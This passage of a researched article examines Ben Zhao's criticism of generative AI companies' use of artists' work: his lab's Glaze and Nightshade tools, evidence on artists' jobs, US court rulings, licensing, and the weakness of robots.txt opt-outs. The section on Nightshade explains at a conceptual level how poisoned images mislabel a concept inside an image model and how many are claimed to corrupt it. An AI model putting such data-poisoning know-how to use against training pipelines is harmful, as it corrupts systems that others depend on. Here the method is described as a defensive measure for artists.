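# Ben Zhao's public criticism of generative AI companies' data practices

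## Who Ben Zhao is and how he came to speak for artists

Ben Zhao is a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago and a prominent academic critic of generative AI, models that learn from large collections of existing work to produce text, images, music or video. Since late 2022 he has argued in interviews, talks and legislative hearings that the companies behind these models destroy artists' livelihoods by taking their work without consent or pay. He also argues that opt-out schemes, under which a company may train on a work unless its owner objects, protect nobody, and that the technology is much less capable than its makers claim. Many artists know him primarily for his laboratory's two free programs, Glaze and Nightshade, which alter pictures so that image generators learn the wrong things from them.

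### A security researcher

Zhao came to the subject from computer security. His University of Chicago profile lists a bachelor's degree from Yale (1997), a doctorate from Berkeley (2004) and more than 190 articles. The early ones deal with computer networks and online social networks; since 2016 he has worked mostly on security and privacy in machine learning. He moved to Chicago from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2017 and leads the SAND Lab (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data) with Heather Zheng, also a computer science professor. The lab has no more than a dozen doctoral students, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), the fullest account of how the lab took up the artists' cause.

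The lab's earlier projects let people spoil data that others were collecting from them without their agreement. Fawkes, which the lab released in 2020, makes tiny changes to photographs of a person's face before the person posts them online. A facial recognition system trained on the altered photographs learns an inaccurate version of the face and then fails to match the real one. The Bracelet of Silence, which disables microphones around the wearer, grew out of Zheng's objection to having a smart speaker in the office she shared with Zhao. Neither tool depends on a law or on the collector's goodwill, and Zhao would approach the artists' problem in much the same way.

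Before 2022, Chicago magazine reports, Zhao thought of AI as mostly a good thing, and he still distinguishes generative AI from the older kinds. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* reports that, in a lecture at the university's anime and video game convention, he praised the older kinds for their use in climate modelling, drug research and car safety. He objects to models that make media and to where their training material comes from.

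### The town hall of November 2022

The idea of using Fawkes for art came from Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator who had left academia after a doctorate in veterinary sciences. She had found Fawkes while looking for a way to shield photographs of herself on her website, and in 2022 she wrote to the lab to ask whether it could also protect her art. It could not, and Zhao recalled in the convention lecture that the question baffled him because he could not see why art needed protecting. Van Deun then told the lab about an upcoming online town hall on generative AI, organized by the Concept Art Association, a group for artists who design characters and settings for films and games. According to Chicago magazine, she had a hunch that researchers who met an interesting problem would probably stay to work on it.

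Zhao happened to be free that day. The host of the University of Chicago's *Big Brains* podcast said in a 2024 interview with Zhao and Zheng that about 500 people were on the call. Zheng listened while cooking dinner and remembered being shocked by what she heard.

Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has designed for Marvel films, led the meeting. She showed a chart of the main companies and the sources of their training data (the examples a model learns from). Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had used LAION-5B, an openly available collection covering more than 5.8 billion images from the web. Ortiz called this "data laundering". She complained that a business could profit from copyrighted and private pictures through an apparently lawful collection, leaving the people who made them with little legal recourse.

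Greg Rutkowski, who has painted for Dungeons & Dragons and the card game Magic: The Gathering, had learned from fans about three months earlier that people were typing his name into image generators. When he searched for himself online, he found pictures he had never made. "Fake works, signed by my name," he told the meeting. Other artists said that AI was taking their jobs. These first-hand accounts are good evidence that AI had harmed some artists, but they don't reliably show how common the harm was, because the speakers had come out of worry. Zhao has drawn on such accounts ever since.

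When Ortiz opened the discussion to questions, Zhao was first in line. He described Fawkes and offered the lab's help. His suggestions included a tool that would turn a picture into digital junk once somebody copied it into a dataset. A gentler option was to trace how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profit. Ortiz wanted a tool that would make a generator return bananas whenever somebody used her name in a prompt.

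Shawn Shan, a doctoral student who had worked on Fawkes, wrote the algorithm for Glaze, the lab's first tool for sabotaging AI mimicry of artists' work. Ortiz gave the lab her entire catalogue for testing. Glaze came out in March 2023, four months after the meeting. Shan, Zhao and four colleagues described it that August at USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field. Their paper won a distinguished paper award, according to the Glaze Project's own list of publications. In January 2023, before Glaze was released, Ortiz and two other artists had filed a class action against makers of image generators.

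### Scraping, training and fine-tuning

The artists' accounts that evening involved two acts, and Zhao objects to both. A company trains a general model on billions of pictures, and a user can then teach the finished model to imitate a particular artist.

The first step is scraping, or copying web content in bulk. A program called a crawler visits web pages, follows their links and downloads what it finds. Image generators need pictures paired with text. The text is often the short description that a website attaches to an image for people who cannot see it, and on an artist's page it may well include the artist's name. Somebody then gathers the pairs into a dataset. LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-5B dataset, says that it only indexes links and stores no images, so a developer that wants to train on the collection has to download the pictures from the listed addresses.

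The developer then trains the model, usually by a method called diffusion. The developer's software covers a picture from the dataset with random noise, and the model estimates that noise, using the caption as a clue. The software measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with other pairs of pictures and captions, billions of times. Eventually the model can turn pure noise and a typed prompt into a new picture, step by step. Zhao uses his two fists to explain the result as two balls joined by a thin connector. One ball stands for how words relate to each other, and the other for visual features such as colour, shape and texture. An artist's name works like any other word, so if it appears with enough of that artist's pictures, typing it will produce something like the artist's style.

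The second act is fine-tuning. A user downloads a model whose developer has made its files public, saves a few pictures by one artist, perhaps a couple of dozen, and trains the model a little longer on those alone. A home computer with a good graphics card can be enough. The model can still draw other things, but it now strongly favours that artist's style, even if the artist's name had no effect on its output before. The user can then share the altered model with anyone. In his convention lecture, Zhao said that this can happen without the artist's consent or knowledge.

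A company's own training and later fine-tuning can both lead to style mimicry, the production of images in a particular artist's recognisable style. Zhao tends not to distinguish between the two in conversation. On the podcast he spoke of artists who find their work "sucked into a model", which could describe either. The University of Chicago Magazine's report of his lecture moves directly from fine-tuning to Rutkowski, whose name it says Midjourney users enter up to 150,000 times a month. But those users are relying on Midjourney's own training and don't need to fine-tune anything.

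The difference matters for judging his argument because different parties are responsible for the two acts, and each act needs its own remedy. Even if every AI company paid to license all the pictures it trained on, a stranger with a graphics card could still copy one illustrator's style. Blocking prompts that contain living artists' names in every generator would still leave their pictures in the training data without payment.

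### What Glaze and Nightshade do

Glaze is a defence against mimicry. An artist runs a picture through it before posting, and it changes the pixels in ways that people barely notice but that alter the style a model detects. A Monet seascape still looks Impressionist to a person, for example, while a model treats it as closer to Cubism. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on such pictures should therefore get the wrong style back. Nightshade, released in early 2024, targets the general model through data poisoning, which means altering training data so that a model learns something false. It changes the apparent subject of a picture instead of its style. Zhao's example on the podcast was a photograph of a cow in a green field. People still see a cow, and the caption still reads "cow", but the model picks up the features of a battered 1960s car. It learns to attach the word to the car, so a later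 request for a cow with a rider in a cowboy hat produces a man in a cowboy hat sitting on the bonnet of a car. Zhao says that one or two hundred such images are enough to corrupt a single concept, even in a model trained on hundreds of millions, and that once 500 prompts have been poisoned the whole model produces little but random pixels. Other researchers have since found ways round both tools. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) reports that the LightShed software can detect and remove the changes.

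Many artists have adopted the programs. In March 2025, Chicago magazine reported more than 5 million downloads of Glaze and more than 2 million of Nightshade. LightBox Expo's speaker biography, *Ben Y. Zhao*, gives the latest figure, more than 13 million for the two combined, across 170 countries. The page is undated, but it mentions a nonprofit that Zhao's project announced only in December 2025. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since someone who installs each new version is presumably counted several times. They also don't show how many images online have been treated with either program.

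### Where he speaks, and what he has at stake

Zhao has expressed his views more in interviews, talks and social media posts than in essays. He appeared on Wisconsin Public Radio on 26 January 2023, two months after the town hall, and the University of Chicago's *Professors Rebecca Willett and Ben Zhao Discuss the Future of AI* records that the programme covered whether the new models could replace artists and writers. His longest interviews are the 2024 podcast and the Chicago magazine profile. He recorded a TED AI talk in San Francisco in October 2024. Until November 2024 he also posted constantly on X, mostly to rebut claims about generative AI. His abandoned profile there reads "Left this dumpster fire".

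Since then, the closest thing to a running commentary from Zhao has been the Glaze Project's account on Bluesky, a rival social network, where he writes some of the posts in the first person. In 2025 he posted about meeting artists at the ECCC convention in March and speaking on a panel at LightBox Expo, an artists' convention, in October, where he promised news of court cases and legislation along with the latest tools. In December he wrote that he had just testified "on the technical side", using working code and benchmarks to argue that data privacy is possible at scale. He had also appeared at a hearing before the Illinois state legislature in November 2023.

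His most recent announced talk was for a joint meeting of the Chicago chapters of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society on 30 September 2026. The abstract, in IEEE's *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*, criticizes his own profession, arguing that economic motives are shaping what the public hears about AI's limits and harms, and that computer scientists should be accountable for how their research is used as well as for its results.

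His own interests are mixed. Glaze and Nightshade are free, and Zheng says Glaze runs on the artist's own computer and sends no pictures back to the lab. But Zhao has also received money from the industry he criticises. His university biography lists faculty awards from Google, Amazon and Facebook, the Google one dated 2011, long before the present dispute.

However, Zhao now has formal roles in the campaign against these companies. LightBox Expo describes him as a key technical expert in several class actions over AI, including Bartz v. Anthropic, which authors brought over the company's copying of their books. The *Order on Class Certification* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites "Expert Zhao" in a passage on requests that Anthropic remove particular collections of books. Expert witnesses are usually paid, so this work may bring him some income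 as well as a platform. He is also founder and president of ETCH, a nonprofit that the Glaze Project announced on Bluesky on 25 December 2025. Both the announcement and the LightBox page give its full name as "Ethnical Technology and Computing for Humanity", in which "Ethnical" must be a misspelling of "Ethical". The LightBox page describes its purpose as advocacy for human creativity and ethical AI. These roles don't make his technical claims wrong, but since 2025 at the latest he has been taking part in the dispute as well as studying it.

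The consequences of his stance that Zhao described to Chicago magazine were modest. Conversations at research conferences have become awkward, in a field where Google, Meta and other companies with large stakes in generative AI pay for much of the research. Soon after Glaze came out, somebody also reported it anonymously to a list of computer viruses, so that downloads set off malware warnings. Zhao blames "tech bros", though nobody has established who did it. Shan, who was about to look for a faculty job, told the magazine he was not worried about crossing the big companies. He said regulators wanted independent advice on generative AI, and very few technologists had no ties to the firms that make it.

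## His charge that AI companies take artists' work and destroy their jobs

Zhao's charge combines several moral and factual claims. He makes the moral ones most clearly in an interview that Dang published in *Protecting Artists from AI* in March 2026. Zhao objected that companies train models on people's work "without consent or credit", and said, "That's wrong." He also treats copying an artist's style as a kind of identity theft, and compared it to wearing someone's skin as a costume.

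He talked more about money and power in interviews with MIT Technology Review in November 2024 and with Freakonomics Radio, in *How to Poison the A.I. Machine* (2025). He said that studios lay off teams of artists and keep one person to run an image generator. He also said that AI companies exploit the years that lawsuits take, because any penalty will be a small expense for them. In the fight over music piracy, he said, the rights holders had the money and the lawyers, whereas now the companies doing the copying have both and many of the people they copy from work alone.

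Zhao told Chicago magazine in March 2025 that AI is undermining itself because it depends on future human artists and is "destroying the pipeline" that produces them.

### Consent and style

Artists who have lost no income can still object that a company used their pictures without asking. Many of the artists whom Zhao's lab surveyed for its paper *Glaze* seem to have felt this way. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) were surprised that most participants worried about scraping without permission or pay, and not only about AI art itself. One participant said they would have no problem with generators if companies asked artists, paid them and charged users for the software.

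The usual reply is that people also learn from work they never paid for. Chicago magazine's profile notes that the young Picasso copied other painters, and it quotes Jordan Hetzer, a graphic designer who regularly uses Midjourney, as saying that its aesthetics "aren't anybody's". Artists have always learned this way, but a person needs years to absorb someone's style and then becomes one more competitor. Fine-tuning a model on that style takes less than 20 minutes, according to Shan and colleagues. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user trained a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and made the model free to anyone.

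"Identity theft" fits some cases better than others. A user who openly makes pictures in Mengert's style may take some of her market but hasn't deceived anyone about who made them. Rutkowski's complaint about fake works carrying his name is much closer to identity theft. In *The New Art Forgers*, Geddes, a legal scholar at Ohio State University, describes AI-made imitations on sale in online marketplaces under real artists' names. Geddes argues that the artists have no remedy under existing law, partly because most of the imitations aren't similar enough to any particular earlier work.

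Copyright protects individual works, not styles. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, defended that rule in December 2025 at a California legislative hearing where he and Zhao sat on the same panel. Without it, he said, the first person to make a rap song could have charged everyone who came after. But Lemley, who disagrees with Zhao about training, was open to treating AI differently when somebody deliberately uses it to imitate a particular artist by name, according to the transcript published by CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation.

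### The evidence on jobs

Zhao often supports his argument with the experiences of people he has met. He told Dang about artists with 20 or 30 years' experience who now drive for Uber to feed their families. His lab also ran a survey that drew 1,207 responses, 96% of them from full-time or part-time artists. Among the artists, 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% thought it would discourage new students. Twenty-four percent believed AI had already affected their own job security, and another 53% expected it to within three years.

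These figures show how worried the artists were, but they don't measure lost work. A person could agree that "some artists" would become less secure while expecting to be fine, and even the 24% is a judgement about security. The way the lab found respondents probably raised the numbers, because people who were already alarmed were presumably more likely to see the survey and answer it. A handful of professional artists shared it with their own groups, and the organisations that helped spread it included the Concept Art Association, which had raised more than $200,000 to fight AI art.

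Job postings are better evidence of lost work. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that after image generators appeared, postings for image-creation jobs on a large online freelancing platform fell by 17% relative to postings for work that AI couldn't easily do. This supports Zhao's view that generators take paid work from artists. But the data end in 2023 and cover only freelance jobs advertised on one platform, so they can't show whether studios have replaced whole teams.

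The best account of what happens inside studios came from Danny Lin, president of the Animation Guild, at the December 2025 hearing. Her members had told her that studios were giving them unusable AI-made material to fix, with much smaller crews than they remembered. This is close to what Zhao describes, but Lin was more careful about the cause. She said AI might not be replacing people one for one, and that it was speeding up older trends such as outsourcing and very small crews. Studios were already sending work to cheaper countries, so a studio that lays off 20 artists and buys an AI subscription might well have laid off some of them anyway.

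KALW's *Stanford hosts special hearing to discuss AI and copyright protections* (2025) reported that OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, called AI an assistive tool for creative professionals. An assistive tool can still lead to job losses. Hetzer, the art director in Chicago magazine's profile, now uses a generator to get rough ideas that he would have got from a junior designer five years earlier, which leaves the junior designer with less to do.

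That example also makes Zhao's point about the pipeline plausible. Lin started in a junior job, revising storyboards, and she doubted that anyone could follow the same route if studios automated that work. Zhao went further at the hearing and blamed AI for the permanent closure of art colleges more than a century old in Chicago and Philadelphia. He gave no enrolment figures, and colleges lose students for many other reasons.

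The idea that AI will destroy its own future is harder to support, because it depends on new models needing a steady supply of new human art, and developers already have billions of pictures. Zhao also told Chicago magazine that human art may command a premium once few people make it. If he is right, higher prices should draw some people back into the profession.

### What US courts have decided

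US copyright law doesn't settle whether Zhao is right about consent, because fair use allows some copying without permission. A company can use artists' work without their consent, as he charges, and still win in court.

In June 2025, two federal judges in Northern California ruled on AI training in cases about books and language models. In Bartz v. Anthropic, one of the cases for which LightBox Expo lists Zhao as an expert, Judge William Alsup held that training on the authors' books was fair use. He rejected the authors' complaint that the model would lead to a flood of competing works, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write.

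Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company but rejected that comparison. He reasoned that a child who learns to write is nothing like a product that lets one person turn out countless competing works with hardly any effort. Meta won because the authors brought too little evidence of harm to their market, and Chhabria expected plaintiffs with better evidence to win often. Under his approach, the evidence about artists' jobs matters legally as well as morally. If illustrators could prove that a model trained on their pictures was displacing the market for those pictures, they would have the evidence of harm that the authors lacked.

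Neither ruling settles the law nationwide or deals with image generators. In June 2026 Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told California senators that more than 100 AI copyright cases were still in the federal courts (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with the authors, agreed in September 2025, covers the company's downloads of pirated books, not its training on them. Alsup had ruled that Anthropic could not rely on fair use for the books it downloaded from pirate libraries to build a permanent collection. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. It left the ruling on training in place and gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

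Anthropic paid less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued it, which fits Zhao's claim fairly well. But US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or more than $70 billion for that many books, so Anthropic is very unlikely to have considered the risk at trial small.

Ortiz's class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies better illustrates his complaint about delay. Judge William Orrick let the artists' main copyright claims go ahead in August 2024, and the case was still pending when Chicago magazine wrote about it in March 2025, more than two years after it began.

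His comparison with music piracy is less apt now that Disney and Universal have sued Midjourney, which they did in June 2025. Some of the rights holders now have at least as much money and as many lawyers as the record companies had. This may not help individual artists much, because a film studio can win damages over its characters and still lay off the people who draw them.

### Licensing, and what it would pay

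Zhao wants AI companies to license the works they train on, by asking the owner first and paying if the owner agrees. At the December 2025 hearing, Lemley argued that the payments would disappoint artists. He used the example of Stability AI, which had a market value of about $1 billion and more than a billion training images. If the company gave half its value to artists, he said, "everybody gets 50 cents."

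Strictly, it is 50 cents per picture, so an illustrator with 1,000 pictures in the training data would get $500. That is still very little for someone who has lost regular commissions. Lemley also expected most licensing money to go to companies that control large collections. Shutterstock has signed a licensing deal, and so has Reddit, which is paid for its users' posts. The actor Jason George, a board member of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, similarly complained that deals with record labels don't necessarily protect the musicians.

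Brendan Morrow, who has worked as an artist in the games industry for more than 20 years, answered Lemley during public comments. He asked why, if the makers of Stable Diffusion can't pay artists fairly without going bankrupt, their right to avoid bankruptcy outweighs the artists'. Lemley's calculations are good evidence that licence fees won't replace lost income, but they don't show that companies are entitled to take the pictures for free. Some artists may care much more about the right to refuse than about the fee.

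Lemley thinks a right to refuse would be worse still. Training collections contain more than 10 billion works, he said, and if every owner had to consent, developers would have no training data or only a strange, skewed selection. Gerard de Graaf, the European Union's envoy in San Francisco, described a partial solution. Collecting societies already negotiate for many small rights holders at once, and they could do the same with AI companies. That would spare developers millions of separate negotiations and give artists some of the bargaining power that Zhao says they lack, though it wouldn't increase the sum to be divided.

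### Tracing a picture back to an artist

At the 2022 town hall, Zhao suggested tracking each artist's contribution to a model, which would divide the money differently. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, similarly presented tracing a model's outputs to its training data as a way to pay or credit contributors fairly.

A study by MIT computer scientists Zheng Dai and David Gifford suggests that pictures generated by large models often can't be traced to particular sources, however good the tracing tools become. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (August 2026) describes "attribution decay", in which the link between a generated picture and any one source fades as the training data grows.

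The simplest way to measure an artist's influence on a generated picture would be to remove their work, retrain the model and generate the picture again from the same starting noise. If the picture hardly changes, the artist contributed little to it. But retraining a model for every artist would take far too much computation. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper by Dai and Gifford (2024), describes a method that avoids this retraining. They trained a group of diffusion models, usually 22, on different but overlapping parts of the data. The models generate a picture together by averaging their estimates of the noise. To remove one artist, the researchers switch off every model that was trained on that artist's work and run the rest. They divided the data so that this never removes anyone else completely.

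With small training sets, the sources that most influenced a generated picture usually looked like it. The resemblance faded as the training sets grew, and some pictures couldn't be attributed to any single source. The Art Newspaper (2026) reproduced an example from the study, which was published in Nature Communications. It shows a picture from a model trained on public domain art by 744 artists, next to the versions the model would have made without each artist in turn. The versions are extremely similar.

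This is a serious problem for Zhao's 2022 suggestion. If leaving out any one artist makes almost no difference, nobody can divide the income from a picture by measuring what each artist added. A company could also argue that no individual artist's work is worth much to it, which would push licence fees down.

However, Dai and Gifford removed one source at a time, and they note that they didn't test removing several together. The 744 artists supplied all the model's training material, even though no single artist was necessary. A flat fee for each picture used in training would require no tracing. The finding also matters less for fine-tuning, since a model fine-tuned on Mengert's work alone plainly gets its new style from her.

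Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggested that the study could complicate intellectual property cases. It might do so where an artist has to connect a particular output to their own work. But Alsup and Chhabria ruled on the copies that companies made for training, and an artist can prove that kind of copying without tracing any output.

At the December 2025 hearing, Zhao said that training data becomes so entangled inside a large model that nobody can cleanly remove a single image or concept. He was talking about attempts to make models forget things, but the same entanglement makes it hard to work out an artist's share.

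### His testimony on training data

Zhao mentioned this hearing in his December 2025 post on the Glaze Project's Bluesky account. The agenda, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), lists it as a joint hearing of that committee and the Senate Judiciary Committee at Stanford on 8 December. By then Zhao was defending a more modest kind of tracking, which would show an artist whether a company had trained on a particular work but not how much the work had contributed.

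Zhao told the committees that the technology is decades old. Storage companies use it to find duplicate files, and he published a paper on a version of it in 2003. An ordinary digital fingerprint would not work here because adding one full stop changes it completely. Zhao's "fuzzy" version slides a small window along the text and computes a short code at every position. A fixed rule then picks a few codes, perhaps ten, to represent the whole work. A copy with scanning errors or small edits should still match at least five or six of them. A company could store the codes without revealing its training data, and a copyright owner could check a work against them.

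One of his students wrote a working version in less than an hour. On an ordinary 2024 processor, it fingerprinted 6.4 million Wikipedia articles in about 3.7 hours. From that result, Zhao estimated that a single graphics chip could process a recent 378-terabyte snapshot of the web in two or three hours if the storage could keep up. These figures are good evidence that the amount of computing required is no excuse, at least for text.

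In the next part of the panel, Juliun Brabon, whose company Stability is unrelated to Stability AI, searched a collection of more than 10 billion training items in front of the committees. He quickly found an image from the cartoon Adventure Time in several datasets, and then photographs of some of the legislators. But these datasets were public, and artists most need to see the companies' private ones.

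Zhao said this kind of transparency would make licensing possible, since artists can't negotiate properly without knowing what a company has already taken. He thought companies would benefit too, because artists who could confirm that their work wasn't in the data would have no reason to sue. Wu (2025) reported in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that OpenAI's Gray told lawmakers not to require such disclosure and said AI companies were already working more with copyright holders.

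The argument continued over AB 412, a California bill that would let copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained on their work but wouldn't require anyone to pay them. Zhao testified for it on 8 June 2026. Eisgrau, speaking against it, said that a fingerprint loose enough to match altered copies of a work will also produce false matches, and that no single system works for text, images, sound and video. Both points are reasonable, but they are much stronger objections to treating a match as proof than to letting an artist make an inquiry.

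The senators passed the bill six to two that day, after narrowing it. Another committee held it on 13 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 412*, and it did not advance. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had told the June hearing that artists could find out whether a model was trained on their work only by suing, and that Taylor Swift could afford to do so but the artists in the room could not.

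## Why he calls opt-outs toothless, and what he proposes instead

AI companies often respond to complaints about consent by letting artists opt out. Zhao told Freakonomics Radio in January 2025 that opt-outs are toothless. An opt-out is only a request, so it relies on the company's goodwill. If the company trains on the work anyway, an outsider can't prove it. With billions of dollars at stake, he argued, nothing forces the company to keep its promise.

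Zhao's argument depends mostly on the claim about proof, because a company that expected to be caught might keep its promise for fear of lawsuits or embarrassment, even if it had little goodwill.

The claim is too strong as a general statement. A web server logs its visitors, so a site's owner can see whether a crawler that gives its real name downloaded pages listed as off-limits in robots.txt. In a US lawsuit, discovery (the stage at which each side must hand over evidence) can expose what a company trained on. But an artist whose portfolio sits on somebody else's platform usually can't see the logs, and very few artists can pay for a federal lawsuit. The model's pictures don't help much either, since the MIT attribution study found that they often can't be traced to any one source.

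In some cases Zhao is right that an outsider can't check whether a company honours an opt-out, because even the site's logs don't show it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI crawlers that Zhao and Shan wrote with researchers at the University of California, San Diego, explains why. Google uses one crawler to collect pages for both its search engine and AI training. A site that wants to appear in search results but stay out of training has to add a robots.txt rule for "Google-Extended", a name that no real crawler uses. Google still downloads the page and decides afterwards what to do with it, so the visit looks the same in the logs whether or not the company honours the request. Apple has a similar arrangement.

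His claim that nothing holds companies to their word is less convincing, at least in Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, developers need permission to mine works whose owners have properly reserved their rights, and the first draft of the accompanying code of practice required signatories to respect robots.txt. US law has no comparable rule. Singapore and Japan have written exceptions into their copyright laws that help AI developers.

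### What artists know about robots.txt

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, two thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. Fifty-nine percent had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, nearly all of that group understood the basic idea, and 75% said they were likely to use it.

The researchers recruited through artists' social circles and professional networks, such as private Discord channels, and asked participants to pass the survey on. Ortiz helped with the survey. About six in ten respondents already used Glaze, which must be far above the rate among artists in general. This makes the 59% more striking, because people who had installed Glaze were presumably more alert to scraping than most, and many of them still didn't know the standard way to object to it.

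Of the artists who were new to robots.txt, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it, but this result deserves less weight because the researchers had just told them that some companies may ignore it entirely.

The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites, found through the member directories of two professional associations. Most of the artists used hosting services that don't let customers edit robots.txt. ArtStation, which hosted about a fifth of the sites, gave artists no control over the file. Of the eight most common services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit it directly, and none of the artists who used that version had done so. The researchers found Wix's editing interface confusing when they tried it.

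Squarespace offered a much easier option, a single switch for asking AI crawlers to stay away, but only 49 of the 293 artists using Squarespace had turned it on. Squarespace overpromised when it told customers that, with the switch on, their sites "won't be scanned to train AI models", because the switch only adds some requests to robots.txt.

So the opt-out would fail many artists even if companies kept every promise. Zhao's argument on the radio was about companies acting in bad faith.

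### Which crawlers obeyed

To test whether companies keep their promises, Liu and colleagues built two small websites. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they controlled and recorded visits between September 2024 and March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed the file. Those seven included the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to collect training data, and the one run by Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. Bytespider, which collects training data for TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and downloaded the pages anyway. The ninth crawler, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without reading the file, and the researchers couldn't determine why it had visited.

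Most of the big companies whose training crawlers visited the sites obeyed robots.txt, even though compliance is voluntary and the sites' owners were not prominent. The result is awkward for Zhao, and he deserves credit for having his name on it.

AI assistants did worse. Most of their crawlers ignored robots.txt, but nearly all of those belonged to small apps and not to the companies Zhao usually has in mind. An assistant's crawler fetches a page because a user has asked a question, and the developer doesn't necessarily train on what it fetches. In November 2024 the researchers prompted a number of assistants to visit their sites. ChatGPT's and Meta's built-in assistants obeyed robots.txt. The researchers also tested 23 crawlers run by outside developers, whose apps people could use inside ChatGPT. Of these, 20 never requested the file and only one fetched it and obeyed it properly.

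The tests also have limits in the other direction. Most of the 24 AI crawlers the researchers looked for never visited, and the tests would have missed any AI crawler that pretended to be an ordinary person's browser. The measurements are also more than a year and a half old, and companies can change their practices at any time.

Even if every AI company obeyed robots.txt, an artist's pictures could still end up in a model. If a fan reposts an illustration on social media, the artist's robots.txt doesn't apply there. Nor does adding the file remove copies that somebody has already made. OpenAI announced the name of its training crawler only in August 2023, a year after Stable Diffusion came out. Zhao's conclusion that opt-outs can't protect artists is therefore better supported than his suggestion that companies will cheat.

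### Blocking, and who gets paid to stop

A website can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler, which doesn't depend on the crawler's operator cooperating. Liu and colleagues estimated that in October 2024 at least 14% of the 10,000 most popular websites were blocking two of Anthropic's crawlers this way. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, offered its customers a one-click option to block AI crawlers. It stopped 17 of them in the researchers' tests, but only 5.7% of the popular sites on Cloudflare had turned it on.

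Blocking crawlers is closer to the kind of defence Zhao likes, but it still has gaps. A site that blocks Google's crawler disappears from Google's search results, and a crawler that hides its identity may still get through. As with robots.txt, whoever runs the server controls blocking, and that is rarely the artist.

Blocking AI crawlers has turned out to be worth money for large publishers. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their robots.txt restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker and Wired, and Dotdash Meredith, which owns People and Investopedia. The link to licensing is less clear for the publisher Future. More than ten of its sites dropped the restriction in May 2024, but its chief executive said that August that it had no partnership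 with OpenAI.

These deals count somewhat against the word "toothless". OpenAI was presumably also paying for other things, such as a lower risk of being sued, but the publishers would have had less to sell if their objections had meant nothing. An illustrator can put the same line in a robots.txt file but will not get an offer from OpenAI. The publishers each had dozens of popular sites, and they had lawyers.

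### Sora 2 and Cara

OpenAI backed away from an opt-out policy under pressure after releasing its video generator Sora 2. When the generator launched on 30 September 2025, copyright owners had to object if they didn't want their characters in users' videos. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman announced that owners would get more control, in something closer to an opt-in.

OpenAI changed course in a dispute about what appeared in the videos, where anyone could recognise a famous cartoon character. The owners could easily prove that their characters had been used, and some of them were among the richest entertainment companies in the world. An artist who suspects that a company has trained on their portfolio has neither advantage, so the episode does not prove that companies give way when enough people complain. The change also did not give artists a say over training.

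The artists' site Cara was in a much weaker position. Zhang Jingna, a Singaporean photographer based in the US, set it up for artists who wanted a site that wouldn't hand their work to AI developers. It has 1.5 million registered users and runs on volunteers and Zhang's own money. Its pages carry NoAI tags, short labels in a page's code that, like robots.txt, only ask crawlers not to use the content for training. The art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced the tags in 2022, but few other sites adopted them. Liu and colleagues found the main one on just 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites.

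*Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that people scraped Cara three times in August 2026. The first scraper, who goes by Heft, took about 12 million images. He announced it as a "fun project" on a Reddit forum for defenders of AI art, according to *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (AsiaOne, 2026). He said it cost him ten dollars, according to *Egy Reddit-felhasználó azt állítja, sikeresen ellopta a Cara teljes adatbázisát* (PCWPlus). Zhang said it cost her a few thousand dollars in server fees.

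The second scraper had never scraped anything before and used generative AI to do it. 林 (2026), in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, describes the resulting collection as about 9 million web addresses of images, and the third collection as about 123,000 images with users' names, locations and posts. The second collection appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Hugging Face left it up on the grounds that it contained only links to public pictures, not copies. LAION describes its own collection the same way.

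Cara's experience strongly supports Zhao's view that a polite request won't stop someone who doesn't care. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because the scrapers were individuals, at least one of them a hobbyist. The scraping was also easy to prove, because Heft boasted about it. One Reddit user argued that Cara had given artists "false security", because bots can see any image that people can. Zhang answered that a door weaker than a bank vault's is not an invitation to break in. Both are right, but only the Reddit user's point helps artists decide what to post.

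Heft later apologised, deleted his collection and joined Zhang in building a tool called Lantern. Artists will make fingerprints of their pictures, and Lantern will search newly published datasets for matches and report where it finds them. This is similar to the checking system Zhao described to California legislators, except that Lantern can search only public collections.

### Making a licence the cheaper choice

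Zhao proposes making it expensive for companies to ignore opt-outs. If enough online images are poisoned with tools like Nightshade, a company that scrapes them has to check every one or risk damaging its model. According to Nightshade's website, the goal is to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data until licensing becomes a realistic alternative, not to break models.

Licensing becomes the cheaper choice when

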